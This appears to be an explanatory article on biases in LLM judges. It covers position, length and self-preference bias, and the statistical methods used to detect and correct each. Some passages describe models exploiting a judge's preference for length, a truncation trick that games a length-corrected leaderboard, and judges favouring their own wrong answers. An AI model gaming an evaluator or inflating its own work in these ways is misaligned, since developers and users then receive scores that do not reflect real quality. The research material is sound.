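# Why self-preference bias in LLM judges is harder to detect and correct than length bias

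## LLM judges and what it takes to find and remove a bias

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses answers, usually ones that other language models wrote. It receives a question, one or more answers and a set of instructions, then scores the answers or chooses between them. People began using LLM judges because much of what language models write, such as a travel blog post, has no answer key that would let a program mark it like a multiple-choice test, and paying people to read thousands of posts is slow and expensive.

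Judges work in three formats, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise. A pointwise judge scores a single answer, say from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A listwise judge ranks a set of answers. Pointwise scoring needs only one judgment per answer, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the scores can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences better, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. *EvoRS* (2026) adds that pairwise verdicts are sensitive to the order in which the answers appear.

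Analysts usually summarize many pairwise verdicts as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks a given model's answer. Some leave ties out of the count, and others treat a tie as half a win for each side.

### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns each comparison in GDPval-AA, a set of 220 professional tasks, to one of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5). The verdicts determine each model's Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856, each plus or minus about 26. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point gap means that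 the higher-rated model wins a little over 51% of the time, so even a slight bias in the judges could change which model comes first.

LLM judges also filter training data, so the next model sees more of whatever the judge overrates. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge model to score synthetic question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 and trains only on pairs that score at least 4. To select training data for its legal models, *LegalOne* (2026) uses a general-purpose LLM to score samples of legal reasoning from 1 to 10 on several qualities and discards any sample that scores below 7 on even one of them.

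The tightest link is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a number for each and shifts towards whatever earns more. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out a common recipe for questions without an answer key. Each question comes with a list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight w. The judge decides for every criterion whether the answer meets it (z = 1) or not (z = 0), and the reward is

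r = Σ w·z / Σ max(w, 0).

Suppose the list has two merits, worth 5 and 3, and one fault, worth −2. An answer with only the first merit and the fault scores (5 − 2) / (5 + 3), or 0.375. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run of this kind with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, in which 50 steps cost about $12 in judging. The average score on the training questions rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. The rise could mean that the answers improved or that they became better fitted to this one judge. To test the second possibility, the experimenters had GPT-5.4-mini grade newly generated answers. The result was in the same direction as the original gain, but it did little to show which explanation was right because both the answers and the judge had changed.

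### One judgment, in both orders

The pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions, shows the whole judging procedure. They instruct the judge to be impartial and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It must briefly explain its choice and then print A, B, or C for a tie.

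GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, both bulleted lists, one from GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When GPT-3.5's list came first, GPT-4 chose it as the more detailed, citing its advice on dress code and language. When the experimenters swapped the order, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's list as the more detailed. The text of both lists was unchanged, and the prompt had explicitly told GPT-4 not to let order affect its decision.

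This is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. The standard remedy is to run every comparison twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer both times and recorded everything else as a tie, so the etiquette question ended in a tie. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, counted a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win, and marked contradictory verdicts as wrong. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, averaged the judge's confidence over the two orders. Artificial Analysis instead assigns positions at random and relies on the number of comparisons to balance out the bias.

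Early judges had severe position bias. On pairs of near-identical answers in 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24% of the time. The best survey of more recent models is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. When every pair appears in both orders, a judge without position bias should pick the first position exactly half the time, so the paper measures bias as the distance from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

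A low bias score on one benchmark does not show that a judge is unbiased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in that survey. But on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs on which the model's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. The model picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for one.

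Position bias is easy to establish in one respect, because nobody has to know which answer is better. Swapping the order of the two answers leaves their text unchanged, so a systematic change in the judge's verdict proves the bias.

### The three biases that Zheng and colleagues named

Zheng and colleagues described position bias together with two other biases, and the three have been discussed together ever since. The second was verbosity bias, also called length bias, which is the tendency to favour longer answers that are no better. To test for it, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91% of the answers, and GPT-4 failed on 9%.

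Zheng and colleagues called the third bias self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology, and used it for judges' possible tendency to favour answers they generated themselves. Most later work calls it self-preference. The evidence for it was much weaker than for the first two. Six models had answered the MT-Bench questions, and the researchers compared each model's win rate under an LLM judge with its win rate under human judges, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself at all. A judge that gives more weight to detail or polish than people do would produce similar gaps no matter who wrote the answers. The researchers concluded that they could not determine from their data whether the bias existed.

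"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" explains why the study did not include a controlled experiment on self-preference. To test for verbosity bias, the researchers could make an answer longer. To test for self-preference, they would have had to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

### Bias, detection and correction

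The padded lists and the swapped answers both fit the same definition of bias. A judge is biased towards a feature if changing that feature changes the verdict even though the quality of the answers stays the same. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned this definition into a procedure in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They record the judge's verdict y on the original material, change one irrelevant feature, for instance by adding a fake citation, and record the new verdict ŷ. The judge's robustness rate for that feature is the share of cases in which y = ŷ.

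Since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, they also repeated the judgment without any edit to see how often the verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, kept its verdict in 92.5% of these repeats and in 78.7% of cases where a fake citation had been added. The difference of 13.8 percentage points is the effect of the citation. Repeats without an edit cannot reveal a bias on their own, however. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly and still had severe position bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly reproducible.

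Detecting a bias means varying the suspected feature while holding quality fixed. Most of the difficulty is in holding quality fixed, because someone has to confirm that the edit didn't change it. It also helps to control other features that might bias the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark that, when testing for anything other than length bias, uses only pairs in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the chosen one. This safeguard is easy to apply because anyone can count words.

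Correction means either removing the feature before the judge sees it or estimating its effect and subtracting it. Length-controlled win rates take the second route for length. Position shows the arithmetic in its simplest form. *DIAL* (2026) describes a family of statistical models that treat display order as one more term in the comparison. In a simple version, the log-odds that the judge picks answer X over answer Y are

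q(X) − q(Y) + b·s,

where q is how good each answer looks to the judge, b is the strength of the position bias, and s is +1 if X comes first and −1 if it comes second. Swapping the answers flips the sign of s and touches nothing else. The average of the two results therefore contains no b, and half the difference between them is b itself.

Removing a bias may not make a judge much more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found position bias even in judges that score one answer at a time, because the judge picks a score from a printed list and some models tend to pick from the top or the bottom. Changing only the order of the list changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Rotating the list necessarily cancels this bias. But compared with ten readings in the usual order, rotation detectably improved agreement with human raters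 in only 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias.

### A feature of the text and a relation to the judge

Length is a property of the text that stays the same whichever model judges it, and an experimenter can change it by padding or trimming the answer. Position depends on how the comparison is laid out, which is even easier to change. Whether the judge wrote the answer depends on both the text and the judge. An answer written by GPT-5.4 is the judge's own when GPT-5.4 judges it but not when Claude Opus 4.6 does, even though the text is identical. No edit to the text can add or remove this relation while leaving everything else unchanged.

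If the judge wrote answer X and gives its own answers extra credit a, the log-odds in the formula become q(X) + a − q(Y) + b·s. Swapping still isolates b. But a is added to q(X) every time the judge compares its own answer with another, so the verdicts reveal only the sum q(X) + a. A judge that writes better answers than its rivals can therefore produce the same verdicts as one that overrates its own answers, and running more comparisons won't show which kind of judge it is.

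Of the twelve biases Ye and colleagues catalogue, self-enhancement is the only one they tested without changing either the answers or the instructions. They changed the judge instead, and divided the score a model gave its own answers by the score other models gave the same answers. Qwen2-72B gave itself 7.64 where others gave it 6.58. ChatGPT was harsher on itself, giving itself 5.21 where others gave it 5.72, but their error rate ignores the direction of the gap and counts both cases as bias. A raw ratio also doesn't distinguish a judge that favours itself from one that scores everybody generously. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, also holds the answer fixed and compares the judge's scores with those of a panel of outside judges. In that study, self-preference persisted after adjusting for generosity. It also persisted when the judges did not know which model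 had written each answer; removing the names still leaves a judge scoring its own answers.

Measuring self-preference bias also requires an opinion about quality from outside the judge. Self-preference is a judge choosing its own answer, which is legitimate when that answer is better and harmful when it is worse. Only the part that quality does not justify is bias. Panickssery and colleagues therefore define the bias by cases in which a model scores its own text higher although human annotators consider the texts equally good. Testing for position bias by swapping two answers requires no outside opinion, and testing for length bias by padding a list requires only assurance that the padding adds nothing.

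Whether self-preference bias is harder to detect and correct than length bias therefore depends on what can replace the missing edit. An independent standard of quality, other judges' verdicts on the same answers, or both could replace it, but each may have its own faults.

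## How length bias is measured and removed

Length is easy to count, and one model's answers vary in length from question to question. An analyst can therefore compare a model's longer answers with its shorter ones, which keeps the author the same. An experimenter who wants more variation can ask the model for longer or shorter answers.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model's score changes when it is told to write longer or shorter answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask chatbots. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer every instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when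 it was told to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people in the data they analysed preferred long answers to a similar degree as the LLM judge. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference, probably much further than they could have exploited that of human raters.

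### The regression, step by step

Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For evaluated model m, baseline b and instruction x, the log-odds that the judge prefers m's answer are

θ(m) − θ(b) + φ·tanh(D/σ) + [ψ(m) − ψ(b)]·γ(x).

The difference θ(m) − θ(b) is the gap in general strength between the two models. D is how much longer m's answer is than the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge in this pairing. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph adds less than the one before. γ(x) is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the two ψ values let difficulty affect the models differently. Removing length bias does not strictly require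 this last term, but it accounts for variation that would otherwise make the estimates noisier.

The researchers estimated γ(x) once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the other models' scores. They estimated φ from variation among a single model's answers. φ is positive if the judge favours the model more on instructions where the model wrote longer answers, and difficulty does not explain the pattern.

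The correction is then simple arithmetic. It sets the length term to zero, converts the remaining log-odds into a probability for each instruction, and averages those probabilities.

In an example with invented numbers, a model is a little weaker than the baseline, so θ(m) − θ(b) = −0.4. Its φ is 1, and its answers to two instructions are each one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The instruction term is 0.1 for one instruction and 0.5 for the other. The log-odds are then 0.46 and 0.86, which correspond to probabilities of 61% and 70% and a win rate of about 66%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.3 and 0.1, the probabilities are 43% and 52%, and the win rate is about 48%, so the model narrowly loses to the baseline instead of beating it comfortably.

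Dubois and colleagues suggest correcting other biases the same way, by adding terms to the regression. This fails for self-preference when there is only one judge, because a term for "the judge wrote this answer" would have the same value on all 805 instructions, so the regression could not separate it from θ(m).

### What the correction changed

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. Other models' win rates also still varied with the prompt (Claude 2.1's went from 18.2% to 30.3%). The remaining gap need not be bias, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

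After the length correction, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, climbed 20 places. An open model whose answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's, each the best of 16 attempts, dropped eight places.

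Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lose and the full-length answers win, so the fitted φ is large and the predicted win rate at equal length is high. This raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2% and left the scores of entries that had not been manipulated almost unchanged.

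They compared their method with two simpler ones. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. A length-normalized win rate divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. In the table, gameability is the spread of a model's scores across the three prompts, relative to its average score.

| Win rate | Gameability | Points gained by truncation | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
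|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 26% | 0 | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 3.6 | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 | 0.98 |

The regression is now a routine check, often in a simplified form. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) predicts the verdict from the length difference alone, then estimates the preference for responses of equal length. This correction changed none of its win rates by more than six points and turned no win into a loss.

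### Matching lengths and calibrating rewards

An evaluator can also compare answers of similar length instead of adjusting the verdicts. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built AdapAlpaca, which keeps baseline answers of several lengths for each instruction and compares a model's answer with one from the same length range. They tested a family of models before and after preference tuning, which is known to lengthen answers. Tuning raised the win rate on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca, but the gain was larger on AlpacaEval, so part of that gain came from length.

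Another method works on reward models, which give each answer a single number and usually learn to do so from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat the reward as the sum of an underlying quality and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus at a given length, they average the rewards of all answers of about that length. Suppose answers of around 2,000 characters average 1.5 points more than answers of around 1,000. Calibration then lowers the longer answer's reward by 1.5 points relative to the shorter one's. In practice, they fit a smooth curve to the rewards instead of taking plain averages. The method needs no retraining and processes 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor.

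On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the best calibration variant raised the scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. Picking training examples with calibrated rather than raw rewards also raised length-controlled win rates, by about 9.5 points for a Llama 3 model and about 7 for a Gemma 2 model. Subtracting a fixed amount per character, a cruder method, had no effect on some reward models and overcorrected others, because reward models use different scales.

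### Planting length in an answer of known correctness

Regression and calibration both estimate the effect of length from answers that happen to differ in it. In a bias-injection test, the experimenter introduces the difference and already knows which answer is right. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, built such a test from school mathematics problems, pairing a correct solution with a wrong one. The correct solutions averaged 103 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the wrong ones 139. The researchers cut each correct solution down to its final number, about 2 tokens, and left the wrong one unchanged. They counted a judge as biased on a pair if it chose correctly before the cut and wrongly after it. Eight judges from 2024 did so on 31.3% of the pairs, a higher rate than for any of the other three biases in the study. Length may not be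 the only reason, because the cut also removed the working, which a judge may reasonably want to see.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 500 of these shortened pairs. They tried two remedies that need no training. One added a warning about length bias to the judge's instructions. The other was self-critique, in which the judge examines its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decides again. The figures are the share of pairs on which the judge chose the correct answer.

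| Judge | Ordinary prompt | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .940 | .952 | .986 |
| gpt-oss-120b | .950 | .944 | .958 |
| Gemma 4 26B | .764 | .754 | .916 |

Self-critique cut Claude's errors from 30 to 7 and Gemma's from 118 to 42, while the warning made little difference. Self-critique worked better when the question named length. Claude scored .948 when asked only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its verdict.

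These gains probably overstate how much self-critique would help in ordinary use. The short answer is correct in all 500 pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 1.000. To show that self-critique improves judgment rather than just making the judge prefer shorter answers, the test would also need pairs in which the long answer is correct.

Yin and colleagues tested seven biases: position, length, majority opinion, emotional tone, cited authority, confident phrasing and formatting. They did not test self-preference, since researchers cannot insert authorship into a text as they can a fabricated citation. In a related check, they told Claude in some trials that the verdict under review was its own and in others that it came from a different model. The results differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. This is reassuring about self-critique, but the check did not test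 whether Claude favours answers it wrote.

### How much length bias recent judges have

On some benchmarks, judges have hardly any length bias left. Norman and colleagues measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench, though they warn against assuming that this holds for other tasks and instructions. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 picked the longer answer in 49.4% of RewardBench pairs whose answers differed noticeably in length, and the longer answer was better in 49.9% of them. Errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out in that total, but GPT-6 was about as accurate when the better answer was more than twice as long as the other (90.7%) as when it was less than half as long (91.7%).

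Other tests find considerable length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) scores judges on padded answers, where zero is neutral and a positive score means a preference for length. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five judges in the study chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so Claude's preference for concision did not stop it from recognizing missing content.

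Length bias also varies by language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures it as the difference between how often a judge and human raters prefer the longer answer. GPT-5 exceeded the human raters by 3.7 points on average over seven languages, but the gap was −4.4 points in English and +12.4 in Spanish. A developer who tested only in English would have corrected in the wrong direction for Spanish. Measuring length bias this way takes one subtraction, whereas the study's measure of self-preference also requires subtracting the excess shown by six control judges.

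### When the longer answer is the better one

All of these corrections make an assumption about how length relates to quality. Huang and colleagues assume that the two are unrelated on average. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplification. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more, subtracting the effect of length also subtracts some of the real difference in quality.

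Hu and colleagues found good evidence that GPT-4 preferred longer answers largely because they contained more information. When they tripled an answer's length by repeating its text, its win rate fell below 50%. Answers to a prompt asking for detail beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones, and win rates rose with the amount of information the answers contained by the researchers' measure.

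*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how a correlation between length and score can be mistaken for severe length bias. Six judges marked answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams against the official marking guides. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with median correlations between +0.60 and +0.74. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had nearly identical average marks (0.875 and 0.868), even though Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long (about 520 characters against 230). Lin's explanation is that an answer covering more of the marking guide is both longer and better, while a generally wordy style earns no extra marks. Correcting scores based on the within-question correlation would therefore have penalized answers for being more complete.

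Researchers can see the drawback of correcting for length when they sort test pairs by length. After the correction in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a reward model became more accurate on pairs where the better answer was shorter and less accurate where it was longer. Some of that loss is harmless, since a model can get every pair of the second kind right just by always picking the longer answer. It is harder to tell how much of the loss reflects real quality. *What Comes Next?* (2026) adjusts scores for length in a story-writing benchmark and notes that such an adjustment cannot show whether judges like verbosity itself or whether the longer outputs met the requirements better.

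Human preferences don't reliably separate length bias from quality either. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators compared outputs written to different standards of quality, and the better output was almost always longer. They preferred the excellent outputs 70.3% of the time, but only 43.7% of the time when the experimenters reversed which output was longer. The average of the two, which balances length, is 57%, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over 50% was associated with length. The experiment cannot determine whether the annotators were biased or the shortened outputs had lost useful analysis.

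Equalizing length can also leave a closely related bias in place. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that compare answers to questions about images. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, which the image does not show. One answer says the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model answers correctly when asked the question directly. The researchers call this informativeness bias. They measure it as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is more informative minus its accuracy when the better answer is less informative. For GPT-4o the gap was 59.0 points, and it was still 44.6 after they equalized the answers' lengths. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 40.6 to 33.7. Counting words cannot detect this bias,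 so Zou and colleagues needed GPT-4o to decide which answer was more informative, which makes the measurement depend on another judge's opinion.

Formatting is closer to length, because much of it can be counted. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text in the same way as characters. But some formatting cues are less obvious in advance. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that every correct mathematics answer in RewardBench had its result in a box, while every wrong one had it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

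### Correcting a leaderboard and correcting a reward

A length-controlled leaderboard changes how people read the verdicts but not the reward that a model is already training on. If that reward favours length, the model will keep learning to write longer responses.

Length bias persists in recent reward models, though its direction has changed in some. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171) and a padded correct answer (477). An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded, but none of the five did. The oldest favoured padding, as expected. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity,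 penalized padding and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues reduced length bias in both directions with a simple operation. They averaged the model's internal activations over padded answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and removed the resulting direction before the model computed its reward. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But they class sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models among the biases that are hard to remove this way.

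A corrected reward can pass a test for length bias and still behave badly in use. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues, a competitor to their own, on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled together, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, three of them with a stronger bias than before calibration. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. The pooled correlation had combined differences between prompts, some of which call for longer answers, with differences between answers to the same prompt.

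The same researchers then trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and scores on a multiple-choice test held steady. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had neither effect. A plausible reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models already tend to favour answers that sound confident.

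They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a correction that works from one that overshoots or shifts the bias onto another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Whether a correction works depends on which model trains against the reward, and that model's answers may look nothing like the test set. A tester can instead train or select with the corrected reward, then measure the quality of the new answers along with features other than length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough of this evidence to show that it worked, and none had checked whether the resulting models became overconfident.

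## Why choosing one's own answer is not yet bias

A strong model acting as the judge should often choose its own answer, because that answer is often the better one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from 2026 answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. The other seven judges put Claude's answers second on average, above roughly 86% of the competing ones, so by their judgment Claude's high ranking of itself was mostly deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but that was still higher than the other judges' figure of about 14%.

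Comparing average scores is no more reliable a test of bias than counting wins. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten recent models to pick 20 one-sentence story ideas from a list of 200, and then to score their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that each used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. The average self-preference that remained was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

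The exclusion matters, since the figure was 0.18 with all ten judges. A second analysis, which kept all ten but let the effect vary by judge, also found no significant self-preference. However, the models wrote none of the text in the selections, so the result may not carry over to judges that read full answers in each writer's own style.

### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

Suppose that a ground truth settles which answer is better in every comparison. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let R be how often the judge votes for itself when its answer is better, and W how often it votes for itself when its answer is worse. The self-preference rate is then

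Acc·R + (1 − Acc)·W.

A perfect judge would vote for itself in exactly the share Acc, so the bias is the self-preference rate minus Acc. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, rearrange this as

bias = (1 − Acc)·W − Acc·(1 − R).

The quantity (1 − Acc)·W is called unearned credit because the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is worse. Acc·(1 − R) is called unrecognized merit because the judge passes over its own answer when that answer is better.

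Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 80% of comparisons. The judge chooses its own answer 95% of the time when it is better (R = 0.95) and 60% of the time when it is worse (W = 0.6), so it votes for itself in 88% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6). A perfect judge would do so in 80%. The net bias is therefore 8 points, which is 12 points of unearned credit from choosing its own worse answers minus 4 points of unrecognized merit from rejecting its own better ones.

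In every 100 comparisons, this judge votes for its own answer 88 times, and 76 of those votes are legitimate and 12 harmful. The harmful votes make up 14% of the judge's self-votes, but 60% of the 20 comparisons in which it should have voted for the other answer. Researchers report both percentages, sometimes for the same judge.

A judge can also make many mistakes and have no net bias. If R drops to 0.85 in the example, unrecognized merit rises to 12 points and cancels the unearned credit. The judge's win rate for its own model is then correct, which is enough for a leaderboard. But the judge is wrong in 24% of comparisons, and a developer who used it to pick training examples would keep the worse answer in each of those.

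### Tasks with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured legitimate and harmful self-preference on tasks where a program can check the answer. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a test of factual knowledge (MMLU), and Python exercises with tests for the code (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, and read each pair in both orders. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but the method is still useful.

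Models that were more accurate on the tasks were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. They also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82.

The table gives the results for two of the largest judges. The last two columns cover only questions that exactly one of the two models got right.

| Judge | Task | Chose itself | Self-votes that were legitimate | Chose itself when wrong |
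|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 57.5% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MBPP+ | 35.1% | 81.0% | 44.1% |

The same judge can be both 97% legitimate and 86% harmful because a strong model is seldom wrong when its opponent is right. Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is right on each of 100 questions. The judge's own answer is right on 97 of them, and it votes for itself on 95 of those. It also votes for itself on the three where its answer is wrong. Then 95 of its 98 self-votes, or 97%, are legitimate, even though it never voted for the opponent when the opponent was right.

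The reassuring half of these results is weaker evidence than it seems. When a strong model is paired with a weak one, the strong model nearly always has the right answer, so it could get a high legitimate share and high accuracy as a judge by choosing itself every time. Part of the correlation between solving and judging therefore comes from how they are measured. The legitimate share also depends heavily on the opponent. On MMLU, 96% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-votes were legitimate against the small Gemma-2-2B, but only 45% were against GPT-4o.

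The 86% also needs careful interpretation, because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and the rate was exactly 100% against five of them. Those five are the weaker opponents, which can seldom have solved a problem that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, so each 100% probably comes from a handful of questions. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the MATH500 experiment, they had only 20 such errors for this model. It gave its own wrong answers 54% of its vote on average, measured by the probability it assigned to each verdict.

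Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that stronger models err less often but are more likely to favour their own answers when they do. On MATH500 this holds for the Qwen models but not for Llama, whose 3B and 70B judges chose their own wrong answers at nearly the same rate (32.7% and 34.3%). MMLU provides better evidence, with the rate rising from 30.1% for Llama-3.2-3B to 73.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 18.7% to 65.4% in the repeat experiment. Even so, a model that chooses its own wrong answer may do so because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong, not because it favours itself. The judges in the table also gave their verdicts without reasoning, and most chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first.

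An answer key also cannot rank two correct solutions, one of which may be clearer or better explained. Chen, Wei and colleagues left such pairs out because a choice between them would depend on style. That makes the measurement clean, but it removes the comparisons that most resemble everyday use of LLM judges, where the judge has to choose among several acceptable answers.

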